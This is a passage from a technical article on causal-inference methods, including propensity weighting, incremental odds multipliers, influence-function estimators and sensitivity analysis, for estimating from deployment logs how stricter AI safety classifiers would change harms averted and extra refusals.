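An analyst may be justified in leaving out the score if they have a better measure of what drives the outcome. *The Use of a Quasi-Experimental Study on the Mortality Effect*, which evaluates heat-wave alerts in Korea, classifies days by both actual and forecast temperature. The forecasts were wrong on 5.5% of days, so some heat waves came without an alert and some alerts came without a heat wave. Since a wrong forecast doesn't change the weather, these errors work somewhat like random assignment. For a safeguard, the equivalent of the actual temperature would be a careful expert rating of how dangerous each request was. The classifier's mistakes would then provide the variation in when the safeguard fires, provided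 they were unrelated to the outcome. That is doubtful if, for example, the classifier makes more mistakes on technical vocabulary, because people who use it probably differ from other users.

### Where usable variation can come from

To estimate an effect, we need firings that depended partly on something unrelated to the outcome, such as a random draw or the date of a software update.

A model's own refusals are partly random because the model samples its words. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, five times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% of prompts received different labels across the five runs. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the likeliest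 next word, 5% to 12% did, though labelling errors caused some of this.

Larsen classed 89% of copyright prompts as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. If a deployed model behaved similarly, its log would contain plenty of evidence about copyright refusals and almost none about self-harm refusals. A developer can measure how likely the model is to refuse each logged prompt by rerunning the prompt many times, if it has kept the model version, settings and conversation history.

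Classifiers with fixed cutoffs need another source of variation, which changes in the safeguard over time can provide. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) points out that a system that always takes one action on Monday and another on Tuesday resembles one that tosses a coin, if both days bring equal numbers of similar inputs. The paper proves that an analyst can average the policies over the whole period and treat the result as a single random policy.

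A staged rollout works the same way. Suppose half of all accounts have a cutoff of 0.8 and the other half a cutoff of 0.7. Requests that score between 0.7 and 0.8 have a propensity of one half, and all others have 0 or 1. The analyst can therefore use the log to estimate what happens at a cutoff of 0.7, but not at 0.6. The propensity model has to include the score but leave out the account's rollout group, because a model with both can predict every firing, which removes the overlap.

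The two groups of accounts must be comparable. Choosing them at random would ensure this and make the rollout a deliberate experiment, but starting with volunteers or a single country would not. Strehl and colleagues also assume that the policy was chosen independently of the data under analysis. A developer that tightens its classifier in response to a wave of attacks violates this assumption, because the strict period will also have the most attackers.

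Outages could be informative for the same reason. If the classifier fails and the system lets every request through, the log will include high-scoring requests on which the safeguard didn't fire. If the system blocks every request instead, the log will include firings on ordinary requests, which almost no other source provides. The developer can score the stored requests later. But this only works if the cause of the outage didn't also change the traffic, as a surge of automated requests would. Users may also react differently to a general breakdown than to a single refusal.

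Differences between products are easier to find, but they are less reliable evidence. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) mentions an earlier method that pools logs from several countries or hospitals to make up for a policy with no randomness. A developer could similarly compare a coding tool with a chat app that has a looser cutoff, but their users want different things. Anthropic's programme for verified life scientists, who get more permissive biology safeguards on some models, presents the same problem because verified scientists and anonymous users could respond very differently to the same refusal.

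### When a new version changes the scores

Some version changes move only the cutoff. New York City lowered its heat alert threshold in 2008, and *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization* cites research that linked the change to fewer hospital admissions for heat-related illness among older people. A given temperature meant the same thing before and after the change, so researchers could identify the days the new threshold affected.

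Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. For the August 2026 update to the model's biology safeguards, which cut fallbacks by about 85% in testing, the company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, developed new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Retraining changes the scores that requests receive, so the update was more than a change of cutoff. The announcement illustrates it as a boundary moving along a line from benign to harmful content, but the requests also moved along that line.

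A before-and-after comparison of requests with the same score would therefore mix any effect of firings with a change in the kind of requests that get that score. Requests that scored 0.6 in August are a different kind from those that scored 0.6 in July, so their outcomes could differ even if firings had no effect. The 85% is also a net reduction. If 1,000 fallbacks became 150 on similar traffic, the new classifier might have removed 850, or removed 880 and added 30.

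The developer can separate the two changes by running both classifiers on the stored requests from both periods. The update provides no comparison for requests on which the classifiers agree. For requests that trigger only the old classifier, the July log contains firings and the August log contains similar requests without them. Judging by Anthropic's description, this group would include many everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Most logs lack firings on such nearly ordinary requests, but a safeguard that starts out too strict produces them. The comparison still assumes that the people asking in July resembled those asking in August. Some users may have stopped bringing biology questions to Fable 5 after a few fallbacks and returned once they heard about the update.

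### Five checks

Bonvini and colleagues observe that overlap is the only standard causal assumption we can, in principle, test with data. The checks below apply to the running example of a million requests and should come before any estimate of an effect.

**Propensities by risk band.** *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) recommends plotting the distribution of propensities separately for treated and untreated cases, and reporting the share outside a range fixed in advance. In its example, a US health dataset of 1,566 people, the propensities run from 0.044 to 0.759 and none falls outside the range. In the running example, a range of 0.01 to 0.99 would exclude 98% of requests. The guide calls a good plot reassuring but not conclusive, because a single number per case can hide gaps. For instance, all 300 firings in the elevated band might involve requests in one language.

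We also need to know why a propensity is 0. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) distinguishes gaps that arise by chance, which a larger sample can fill, from structural ones. We can't always tell which kind we have by counting. Even if the safeguard never fired in 980,000 ordinary requests, its true firing rate could still be about three in a million. But a developer can read the safeguard's code to see whether it could ever fire on those requests, whereas medical researchers have to ask experts whether some patients could ever have received a drug.

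**Firings where the policy would change**
This table shows what the log contains in each band and what δ = 3 would add. The cases of misuse are calculated from the rates in the original example.

| Risk band | Propensity | Logged firings | Misuse after those firings | Extra firings at δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elevated | 0.02 | 300 | 3 | 565 |
| Borderline | 0.30 | 1,200 | 120 | 1,050 |
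| Extreme | 0.95 | 950 | 475 | 33 |

Hardly any of the new firings would fall in the extreme band, so the total of 2,450 logged firings overstates the useful evidence. Whether the 300 firings in the elevated band are enough depends on the outcome being measured. They would be enough to estimate the share of users who give up on a task to within about 6 percentage points. But three cases of misuse among 300 firings are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The misuse rate without a firing is 1%, so one couldn't tell from the log whether firings in this band prevent most misuse or double it.

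**Effective sample size.** Weighting makes some requests count more than others, which reduces precision. If w is the weight on each request, the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of requests when all the weights are equal, and it approaches 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined. *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (2026), an economics paper, describes it as the size of the unweighted sample that would give the same precision. The paper reports effective sample sizes that are all above 95% of the actual sample, as evidence against overlap problems.

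That inference would fail for a safeguard. At δ = 3, the effective size of the whole log is about 997,600 out of 1,000,000, because each of the 980,000 ordinary requests keeps a weight of 1. If the safeguard has a fixed cutoff, all the weights equal 1, so the effective size is 100% of the log even though the log contains no usable evidence. Wu and colleagues warn that extreme propensities lead to very low effective sample sizes under conventional weighting, but with the odds multiplier the effective sample size stays high and no longer reveals the problem.

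The effective size is more useful when computed only over the requests on which the safeguard fired, since those are scarce. At δ = 3, the 2,450 firings have an effective size of about 2,170. For a policy that fires on every request in the upper three bands, the effective size drops to about 520, because each elevated firing has a weight of 50.

**Calibration.** Some systems log the propensity, which is the probability that the safeguard fires on a given request. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate it. The safeguard should fire on about 30% of the requests with a logged or estimated propensity of 0.30. If the propensity in the elevated band is 0.02, the expected number of firings there is 300, and with chance variation alone the count would usually fall between about 266 and 334. An analyst who estimated the propensities should check them on data that wasn't used to fit them.

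Strehl and colleagues show that errors in small propensities can have large consequences, because the weights divide by the propensities. If the estimate is 0.01 and the truth is 0.02, evaluating a policy of always firing gives each elevated firing a weight of 100 instead of 50. With the odds multiplier at δ = 3, the same mistake raises the weight only from 2.88 to 2.94. Errors matter more in the borderline band, where an estimate of 0.10 instead of 0.30 would raise the weight from 1.88 to 2.50.

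A propensity model can pass this check and still be useless. In the network security example, the model without the score gives every request a propensity of 0.2, and the safeguard fires on exactly 20% of requests. Repeating the check within narrow ranges of the score reveals the problem, because the safeguard fires on 0% of requests below the cutoff and 100% of those above it.

One check is what share of the extra firings have a counterpart in the log. Sachdeva and colleagues define "support divergence" as the share of the new policy's decisions that the old policy would never have made. It is always 0 for the odds multiplier but may be higher for a real candidate. The candidate from the previous section fires on 10% of elevated requests, 30% of borderline ones and 99% of extreme ones. Suppose shadow deployment shows that it also fires on 0.1% of ordinary requests.

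The candidate would add 2,220 firings: 1,200 in the elevated band, 40 in the extreme band and 980 in the ordinary band. The 980 make up 44% of the extra firings, but the support divergence is only about 0.1% because the formula divides them by all the traffic. With the invented effects used earlier, the other 1,240 firings would cause about 482 abandoned tasks. The 980 could cause anywhere from 0 to 980 more, and the log can't narrow that range, which is about twice the size of the estimate for the other firings.

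### When to stop

If every propensity is 0 or 1 once the features include the score, the developer should stop the analysis of the odds multiplier and not report the resulting zero as a finding. The analysis should also stop if overlap exists only when the score is left out, unless the analyst can defend a substitute such as the expert ratings. If the analysis stops, the developer has to compare inputs around the cutoff, find a usable change in the safeguard's history, or deliberately add randomness.

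Thin evidence is harder to judge, because no single effective sample size is adequate for every decision. A sensible rule is to stop when the data could not distinguish an effect that would justify the stricter safeguard from one that would rule it out. In the running example, the developer could estimate abandoned tasks in the elevated band but should not estimate misuse there. It is best to set this rule before looking at any outcomes, so that the results cannot influence the choice of rule.

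Switching to a more sophisticated estimator is unlikely to help. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026) compared methods in 45 simulated scenarios with different degrees of overlap. Almost all the methods performed poorly when overlap was low, even with correctly specified models. A narrow margin of error from a simple regression is not a reason to continue either, because, as Bonvini and colleagues note, extrapolation only replaces visible uncertainty with bias.

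If the log can't answer the original question, it may still answer a narrower one. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers with poor overlap to choose one main estimand and treat any others as supplementary. For the candidate safeguard, the main estimand could be the effect of the 1,240 extra firings that have counterparts in the log. For the ordinary band, the developer would either report the full range of 0 to 980 abandoned tasks as a supplementary result or change the candidate so that it no longer fires there. If nearly all the planned firings fall where the safeguard has never fired, the narrower question covers little of the original one, and the developer needs new data.

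## Estimating the effect for single decisions

Suppose the log passes these checks and a firing on one request affects only the outcome of that request. (When one firing changes later ones, the method multiplies weights together over time.) Let Y = 1 if harm follows a request and 0 if it doesn't, and let ψ(δ) be the average of Y if the odds of firing were δ times what they are now.

We need two assumptions to estimate ψ(δ) from the log. The first, consistency, is that the logged outcome equals the potential outcome for the action taken, or Y = Y(A). This fails if "firing" covers several actions, such as blocking some requests and rerouting others. It also fails if firing on one user's request affects another user's outcome, as when OpenAI suspends a whole organization over one person's requests.

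The second is the condition of no unobserved confounding described earlier. It lets us estimate μ₁(x) from the logged requests with features x on which the safeguard fired, and μ₀(x) from those that passed. Putting Kennedy's odds formula into the general formula for a changed policy gives

ψ(δ) = E[ (δπμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀) / (δπ + 1 − π) ]

The estimate does not require the usual overlap assumption. The log has no value of μ₁ for ordinary requests, but the formula multiplies μ₁ by π, which is 0 for those requests, so ψ(δ) is still well defined, as Bonvini and colleagues point out.

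### The weighting estimator

We can also estimate ψ(δ) without modelling outcomes at all, by reweighting the log until it resembles a log from the stricter safeguard. The weights are the ratios of new to old probabilities from the weak overlap proof. With D = δπ + 1 − π as before, they are q/π = δ/D for a firing and (1 − q)/(1 − π) = 1/D for a non-firing. One expression covers both cases:

W = (δA + 1 − A) / (δπ + 1 − π)

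The estimate of ψ(δ) is the average of W × Y over the whole log. This is correct because, among requests with the same features, a share π has weight δ/D and average outcome μ₁, and the remaining 1 − π has weight 1/D and average outcome μ₀. The average of W × Y for these requests is therefore (δπμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀)/D, the same quantity as before.

By the same proof, W never exceeds δ for a stricter safeguard. If the policy were to always fire, each logged firing would instead have a weight of 1/π, which has no upper bound.

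| Risk band | π | Weight on a firing, δ = 3 | Weight on a non-firing, δ = 3 | Weight on a firing, "always fire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated | 0.02 | 2.88 | 0.96 | 50 |
| Borderline | 0.30 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 3.33 |
| Extreme | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.34 | 1.05 |

Kennedy explains why small propensities cause so few problems here. The weight on a firing is 1/(π + (1 − π)/δ), so the method adds 1/δ times the probability of not firing to the propensity before dividing. In the elevated band at δ = 3, it divides by 0.35 instead of 0.02.

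### Harms averted in the running example

The earlier calculations assumed that firings prevented no misuse. Now suppose they do prevent harm, at these invented rates:

| Risk band | Harm rate without a firing | Harm rate with a firing | Harms now | Harms at δ = 3 | Harms averted | Extra firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elevated | 1% | 0.2% | 147.6 | 143.1 | 4.5 | 565 |
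| Borderline | 5% | 1% | 152.0 | 110.0 | 42.0 | 1,050 |
| Extreme | 40% | 10% | 115.0 | 105.2 | 9.8 | 33 |
| All | | | 414.6 | 358.2 | 56.4 | 1,648 |

In the borderline row, for example, the log has 1,200 firings, with 12 harms after them, and 2,800 requests that passed, with 140 harms after them. The weighted total of harms is 12 × 1.875 + 140 × 0.625 = 110.

Over the million requests, tripling the odds of firing lowers expected harms from about 415 to 358 and adds about 1,648 firings. That is an average of about 29 extra firings per harm averted, but the number varies widely by band, from about 3 in the extreme band to 25 in the borderline band and 125 in the elevated band.

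If we know the propensities and have a label for every outcome, the standard error of the estimated 56.4 harms averted is about 6.3. Each harm in the log adds W − 1 to the estimated change, and because harms are rare, the variance is close to the sum of (W − 1)² over all the harms, which is about 39.9. The 95% interval runs from about 44 to 69 harms averted, or one for every 24 to 37 extra firings.

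The estimated total of 358 has a standard error of about 18.5 and is much less certain than the change. Most of the harms appear in both the current total and the projected one, so much of the random error cancels when we subtract. A developer should therefore calculate the standard error of the change directly.

A policy of always firing on requests in the upper three bands would avert about 245 harms, with a standard error of about 43. The elevated band accounts for 88% of the variance, because each firing there has a weight of 50 and we expect only 0.6 harms after the 300 firings. About 55% of such logs would contain no harm after a firing in that band. The estimate would then omit the 30 harms that should remain there, and the standard error calculated from the log would also shrink, so the analyst would see no sign of the problem. A single harm after a firing in that band would add 50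 to the estimated total under "always fire", compared with 2.9 at δ = 3.

A better estimator wouldn't remove this difficulty. Bonvini and colleagues cite a proof that the variance of any well-behaved estimator of the average treatment effect has a lower limit that contains 1/π. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) illustrates the result with a standard estimator that combines weights and an outcome model. The estimator's intervals become wide and unstable as overlap gets worse.

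### The influence-function estimator

Weighting relies entirely on the propensities. Another approach is to model the outcomes as well, then put the estimates of μ₁, μ₀ and π into the formula for ψ(δ). Both approaches work if simple models of the right form describe the safeguard and its users. Flexible machine-learning models learn more slowly from data, and with either approach their errors carry over almost fully into the estimate of ψ(δ).

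Kennedy's main estimator corrects for most of that error using an influence function, a kind of derivative that measures how the answer responds to small changes in the distribution of the data. For each request, it calculates

ξ = (δπμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀)/D + W(Y − μ_A) + δ(μ₁ − μ₀)(A − π)/D²

where μ_A is μ₁ if the safeguard fired and μ₀ if it didn't. The estimate of ψ(δ) is the average of ξ.

The first term is the prediction from the outcome models. The second is the actual outcome minus that prediction, weighted as before, so this term raises the estimate if the models predict too little harm. The third corrects for errors in the propensities. When the estimate of π is slightly off, so is q, and the derivative of q with respect to π is δ/D². The resulting error in the answer is approximately this derivative times the effect of a firing, μ₁ − μ₀, times the average gap between A and the estimated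 π.

Only the average of ξ has a direct meaning, and its value for a single request can be surprising. In the elevated band at δ = 3, for example, ξ is 2.87 for a firing followed by harm and −0.018 for a firing without harm.

The procedure uses sample splitting, also called cross-fitting:

1. Divide the log at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside and use the other four to fit models for π, μ₁ and μ₀.
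3. Use those models to calculate ξ for every request in the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has had its turn, then average all the values of ξ.
5. Divide the standard deviation of ξ by the square root of the number of requests to get a standard error. For the change from the current policy, use ξ − Y in place of ξ.

Splitting matters because a flexible model can partly memorize the outcomes it trained on. Its errors on those requests would be too small, so the second term would correct too little. The theory also assumes independent observations, an assumption that fails when a log has many requests per user. It would be sensible to keep all of a user's requests in the same part and to cluster the standard error by user. Kennedy's R package, npcausal, implements the basic procedure.

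In the running example, the estimator has a standard error of about 6.1 with estimated propensities, compared with 6.3 for weighting with known propensities. This gain in precision is small, and the main reason to use the estimator is that it is less sensitive to errors in the models.

### How accurate the models have to be

Bonvini and colleagues show that the remaining bias is at most a constant times

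(error in π)² + (error in π) × (error in μ)

where each error is a root-mean-square average over requests. Multiplying two small errors gives a much smaller one. The bias becomes negligible in large samples if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of requests. Sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the models can learn considerably more slowly than the final estimate does.

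At n = 1,000,000, n^(−1/4) is about 0.03, but we can't use that as a threshold for judging a safeguard's log. The square of 0.03 is about 0.001, or 1,000 harms per million requests, and we're trying to measure a change of 56. The condition describes what happens as logs grow, so we can't use it to decide whether a particular log is long enough.

The rate is also harder to reach with many features. According to Bonvini and colleagues, it can be reached for functions with α derivatives if there are fewer than 2α features, or if only a few features matter. A classifier score and a handful of account traits might be few enough. If the features are a thousand-dimensional numerical representation of the full text, the function would have to depend on only a few of those dimensions or be implausibly smooth.

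Kennedy's estimator can't be doubly robust, as many estimators of the average treatment effect are. A doubly robust estimator converges on the right answer if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct. Kennedy's target policy is defined by a multiple of the current odds, so an analyst who gets those odds wrong will evaluate the wrong policy. The squared error in π therefore stays in the bias even when the outcome models are perfect.

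The borderline band shows the size of the problem. Suppose the log is so large that we can ignore chance, and the analyst knows the harm rates exactly but misjudges the propensity, which is really 0.30. These are the estimated borderline harms at δ = 3:

| Estimated propensity | Weighting | Outcome models alone | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (correct) | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 0.27 | 114.3 | 115.8 | 109.8 |
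| 0.10 | 146.7 | 160.0 | 93.3 |

With the small mistake, the influence-function estimate is off by 0.2 harms and the others by 4 to 6. With the large mistake, all three are badly wrong. The estimate from the outcome models alone exceeds the 152 harms in the log, which would imply that a stricter safeguard causes harm.

More data can make a wrong model more misleading. In Kennedy's simulations, 95% confidence bands based on wrongly specified regressions contained the true curve 77% of the time with 500 observations but only 12.4% of the time with 5,000, because the bands narrowed around the wrong curve. With 5,000 observations, bands based on flexible models contained the true curve 94.2% of the time, or 89.4% when Kennedy gave the models distorted versions of the features.

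The developer can avoid much of this by recording the propensities. If a safeguard fires partly at random and the log stores the probability that it fires, the third term of ξ is unnecessary, and errors in the outcome models don't bias the estimate in large samples.

### A confidence band over δ

A developer will usually want to look at several values of δ. For the running example, the weighting estimator gives:

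| δ | Extra firings | Harms averted | Standard error | Extra firings per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 959 | 35.5 | 4.0 | 27 |
| 3 | 1,648 | 56.4 | 6.3 | 29 |
| 5 | 2,656 | 81.7 | 9.1 | 33 |
| 10 | 4,330 | 113.1 | 12.7 | 38 |

The cost per averted harm rises because more of the new firings fall in the elevated band, where a firing prevents less.

An ordinary 95% interval covers the truth 95% of the time at one value of δ chosen in advance. Someone who scans the whole curve for the most attractive point needs a band that contains the entire true curve 95% of the time. Kennedy constructs one with a method called the multiplier bootstrap:

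1. At each δ on a grid, subtract the estimate from every request's ξ and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Give each request a random sign, +1 or −1, and use the same sign at every δ.
3. At each δ, add up the signed values and divide by √n. Record the largest absolute result on the grid.
4. Repeat thousands of times and find the value c that 95% of the recorded results fall below.
5. Draw the band c standard errors above and below the curve.

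The models need no refitting, so this is quick even for a large log. The band uses c in place of the usual 1.96, so it is somewhat wider than a set of separate intervals.

We can also use the band to test whether the treatment has any effect. If it has none, the true curve is flat, so we can reject "no effect" when no horizontal line fits inside the band. Kennedy used this test to study how incarceration affects marriage, with data from a survey that followed 4,781 young Americans. At the end of the survey, 29.4% were married. The estimated share fell to 23.6% when the odds of incarceration each year were multiplied by four, but rose to only 29.7% when the odds were halved. No horizontal line fit inside the band, though the result was narrow (p = 0.049).

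For rare harms, it is better to draw the band around the change from current policy. In the running example, the interval for total harms runs from about 375 to 455 at δ = 1 and from 322 to 394 at δ = 3. A horizontal line at 385 passes through both, so the test would find no effect between those values, even though the estimated change is almost nine standard errors from zero. (The change is exactly zero at δ = 1, so the grid for this band has to leave out that point and its immediate neighbourhood.)

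### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis would let a developer say, for example, that there is a 90% chance that tripling the odds averts at least 48 harms. The usual approach draws many plausible versions of π, μ₁ and μ₀ from a fitted model, calculates ψ(δ) for each, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. However, flexible Bayesian models pull their estimates towards simple patterns to avoid overfitting, which can shift the estimate of ψ(δ) or make its interval too narrow.

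Schmidt and Wikle fix this after fitting the model. For each draw, they calculate the influence function for every request, average the values using random weights, and add that average to the draw's ψ(δ). This is a Bayesian version of Kennedy's correction, and it leaves the original model unchanged. The analyst can reuse the same draws for other values of δ or other interventions.

They tested the correction on simulated data with features distorted to make the relationships harder to learn. They used SoftBART, a model that adds together many small decision trees with smoothed splits. With 5,000 observations, its uncorrected 95% intervals covered the truth 87.8% of the time. The corrected intervals covered it 95.2% of the time and were slightly narrower, so the improvement came from centering the intervals more accurately. Kennedy's estimator with a mixture of machine-learning models reached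 92.5% coverage.

Their medical example resembles a safeguard's log more closely. They estimate how average LDL cholesterol among 2,340 US adults would respond to changes in the odds of taking a statin. Many of the propensities are near zero because young, healthy people rarely get the drug. The estimated average was about 13 mg/dL lower at the highest odds than at the lowest. Schmidt and Wikle warn that the guarantees for their intervals may not fully hold here, since their proof for SoftBART requires propensities bounded away from 0 and 1.

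A developer could satisfy that requirement in the running example by dropping the ordinary band, where no δ changes anything, and analysing the other 20,000 requests. But the SoftBART proof also assumes normally distributed errors in the outcome, which a yes-or-no harm doesn't have. The theory also covers only one δ at a time. The method looks promising for safeguards, but a developer should first test it on simulated logs with realistically rare harms.

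### When harm is very rare

Harms are relatively common in the running example, at over 400 per million requests. Suppose every harm rate were a hundred times lower, as it might be for serious attacks. Tripling the odds of firing would then avert about 0.56 harms per million requests, with a standard error of 0.63. The log would need about 5 million requests for the effect to be about two standard errors from zero, and even then it would contain only about 20 harms.

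With so few events, the normal approximation behind these intervals is unreliable. A log might contain no harms after firings by luck, and an outcome model might then estimate the harm rate after a firing as zero. Bounded weights limit how much any one harm can move the estimate, but they don't fix the shortage of events, and missing outcome labels make it worse. The developer may need to use a more common outcome that comes before the harm, such as whether the user obtained usable instructions.

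### Hidden confounding

All of these estimators assume that the log contains everything that affects both whether the safeguard fires and whether harm occurs. If the safeguard also uses account trust signals that the analyst can't see, the cases where it fires will differ from the cases where it doesn't in ways that no reweighting on the logged features can remove.

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (Shen, Bacak and Kennedy, 2026) adapts a model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum to the odds multiplier. The model's one parameter, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which the odds of a firing may differ between two requests with identical logged features. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and at Γ = 2 an untrusted account could have twice the odds of a firing that a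 trusted one has on the same request.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds are simple to calculate. Among borderline requests, for example, the logged harm rate was 1% when the safeguard fired and 5% when it let the request pass. At Γ = 2, the model lets us multiply or divide the odds of harm by 2 to bound the rates we didn't observe. If the safeguard had fired on the requests that passed, their harm rate could have been as high as 1.98%. Similarly, if it had not fired on the others, their harm rate could have been as high as 9.52%.

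The method treats the new policy as a fresh random draw for each request. At δ = 3, 39.4% of borderline requests would go from passing to a firing, and 13.1% would go the other way. In the worst case, the harm rate changes by

0.394 × (0.0198 − 0.05) + 0.131 × (0.0952 − 0.01) ≈ −0.0007

This is about 3 harms averted among the 4,000 borderline requests, compared with 42 if there is no hidden confounding. Repeating the calculation for all the bands gives:

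| Γ | Harms averted at δ = 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 |
| 1.5 | 30 to 75 |
| 2 | 6 to 84 |

The range includes zero once Γ passes about 2.1, even before we allow for sampling error. In the worst case, the safeguard already fires on the requests where firing does the most good, so redrawing its decisions loses some of that benefit.

In practice, a stricter safeguard would probably keep its existing firings and add new ones. We can adapt the calculation by letting 26.25% of borderline requests switch from passing to triggering the safeguard and none switch the other way, with similar changes in the other bands. If the new firings fall at random among otherwise identical requests that now pass, the safeguard averts at least 42 harms at Γ = 2, and the range doesn't reach zero until Γ is about 5.3. The conclusion is therefore much more robust for a safeguard that only adds firings.

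Shen and colleagues applied their method to a national survey of US adolescents to test whether being a victim of violence makes people more likely to offend later. The estimated effect held for any Γ below 3, or below 2.1 after they allowed for sampling error. Their bounds may be wider than necessary. Their proof for the confidence intervals also assumes an outcome with a smooth distribution, which doesn't fit a yes-or-no harm, so a developer should check the intervals by simulation.

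A developer can't learn the true Γ from the log, but can get a rough sense of its scale by leaving out a feature the log does contain, such as account age, and measuring how much that feature changes the odds of a firing among otherwise similar requests. If known features often change those odds fivefold, the fact that a conclusion holds at Γ = 2 is little reason to trust it.

A developer can sometimes judge how many requests a hidden factor affects more easily than how strongly it affects them. *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding* (Bonvini and Kennedy, 2019) uses the share of cases that remain confounded after adjustment as its parameter. A developer might know, for example, that hidden trust signals apply to at most 5% of accounts. The paper's bounds are for the average treatment effect, so someone would have to rework them for the odds multiplier.

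## Estimating the effect when one firing changes later ones

The method so far treats every logged request as a separate case. But requests in the same conversation or account are linked by carryover, which means that a firing on one request can change the outcomes of later requests and the chance that the safeguard fires on them.

Anthropic's Fable models show both effects. When a safeguard reroutes a request in one of the company's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker Opus model until the user switches back, so Opus also answers later questions that would never have triggered the safeguard. If the user switches back, the safeguard may fire again, because the classifiers check the whole conversation and the original request may still be in it.

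At OpenAI, carryover can extend to a whole account. According to OpenAI's help page on the additional checks for GPT-5.6, new risky activity can prolong the period in which the company checks every request, so the duration varies by account. The company also planned for activity in Codex, its coding tool, to affect requests in ChatGPT, and vice versa.

Ignoring carryover can produce impossible results. Suppose 1,000 conversations each contain three borderline requests, and the safeguard fires with probability 0.30 on each request it checks. Once it fires, the weaker model answers that request and the rest of the conversation, and the safeguard doesn't run again. The log would contain about 300 firings on first requests, 210 on second and 147 on third, or 657 in total. An analyst who treats the 2,190 checked requests as separate cases would predict 1,232 firings at δ = 3, but the safeguard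 can fire only once in each of the 1,000 conversations. The correct figure is about 916, because a stricter safeguard fires earlier and so checks fewer requests. The weaker model would answer about 2,287 borderline requests, up from 1,467.

### The time-varying propensity score

To allow for carryover, we number the decisions in a conversation or account 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let A_t be 1 if the safeguard fires at decision t and 0 if it doesn't, and let X_t and Y_t be the features and outcome of that request. The history just before decision t is

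H_t = (X₁, …, X_t, A₁, …, A_{t−1}, Y₁, …, Y_{t−1})

The time-varying propensity score is the probability of a firing given this history:

π_t = P(A_t = 1 | H_t)

For a safeguard, the history should record whether the conversation has already fallen back, whether it still contains an earlier blocked request, how many recent flags the account has, and whether the account is under additional checks. It must leave out anything that happens after decision t, such as the user's reply to a refusal.

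The assumption of no unobserved confounding now has to hold at every decision. Given the history, whether the safeguard fires must be unrelated to the outcomes that would follow with or without a firing.

An ordinary regression doesn't solve the problem, even if it includes all the features. Suppose a firing leads a user to reword the next request, and the new wording affects both whether the safeguard fires again and whether harm follows. Controlling for the wording removes part of the first firing's effect from the estimate, but leaving it out confounds the estimate of the second firing's effect. Weighting avoids both errors because it uses the wording only to calculate the chance of the second firing.

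### Limiting the question to recent decisions

With carryover, an outcome can depend on the whole sequence of earlier decisions. Three yes-or-no decisions have eight possible sequences and 20 have more than a million, but we observe only one. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) defines effects in this setting for a single unit followed over time. The paper studies a hedge fund that randomly assigned trading orders to people or to computer algorithms.

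Their solution is to keep the early part of the sequence as it happened and vary only the most recent decisions. This makes it possible to estimate the effect from one series, but the quantity being estimated depends on what happened earlier in that series.

Wu and colleagues combined this idea with Kennedy's odds multiplier. Their method has five steps:

1. **Choose the intervention.** At each decision, multiply the odds implied by π_t by δ. The multiplier can differ between decisions, but we'll keep it constant.
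2. **Choose the window.** Pick a number t₀ and apply the intervention to the current decision and the t₀ before it, which makes t₀ + 1 decisions. Everything earlier stays as it was. The target is the average outcome at time t under this partly changed sequence.
3. **Estimate the propensities.** Fit a model for π_t that uses the history, or use logged probabilities if the system records them.
4. **Multiply the weights.** Each decision s has the same weight as before, W_s = (δA_s + 1 − A_s) / (δπ_s + 1 − π_s). The combined weight for the outcome at time t is M_t = W_{t−t₀} × … × W_t.
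5. **Average over time.** In a series of T decisions, the estimate is the average of M_t × Y_t from t = t₀ + 1 to T.

For example, suppose an account sends three borderline requests and t₀ = 2. The safeguard has a 0.30 propensity to fire on each of the first two requests. It lets the first pass and fires on the second. The firing puts the account under additional checks, which raises the propensity for the third request to 0.50, and the safeguard fires again. At δ = 3, the combined weight is 0.625 × 1.875 × 1.5 = 1.76. An analyst who left the additional checks out of the history would use 0.30 for the third request too and get a weight of 2.20, 25% too large.

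The window moves along the series, each time starting from the history that actually occurred, so the estimate describes a stricter safeguard that began t₀ decisions ago, not one in place all year.

Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference with spatio-temporal data*, point out that this distinction disappears if outcomes depend only on decisions inside the window. Their interventions follow a distribution fixed in advance, but the odds multiplier starts from the current propensities, so it also requires that those propensities not depend on firings before the window. Account-level checks that last for weeks would violate this condition.

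### Why the variance needs an upper bound

The variance of M_tY_t, given the history before the window, is

E[(M_tY_t)²] − (E[M_tY_t])²

Estimating it by replacing both averages with values from the log always gives zero, however uncertain the estimate is. A single series has only one value of M_tY_t at each time, so the calculation subtracts the square of that value from itself.

Wu and colleagues therefore drop the second term. That term is a square and can't be negative, so the first term alone is at least as large as the variance. They estimate the first term by (M_tY_t)², add these values over the series and divide by (T − t₀)². The square root of the result is the standard error for a 95% interval.

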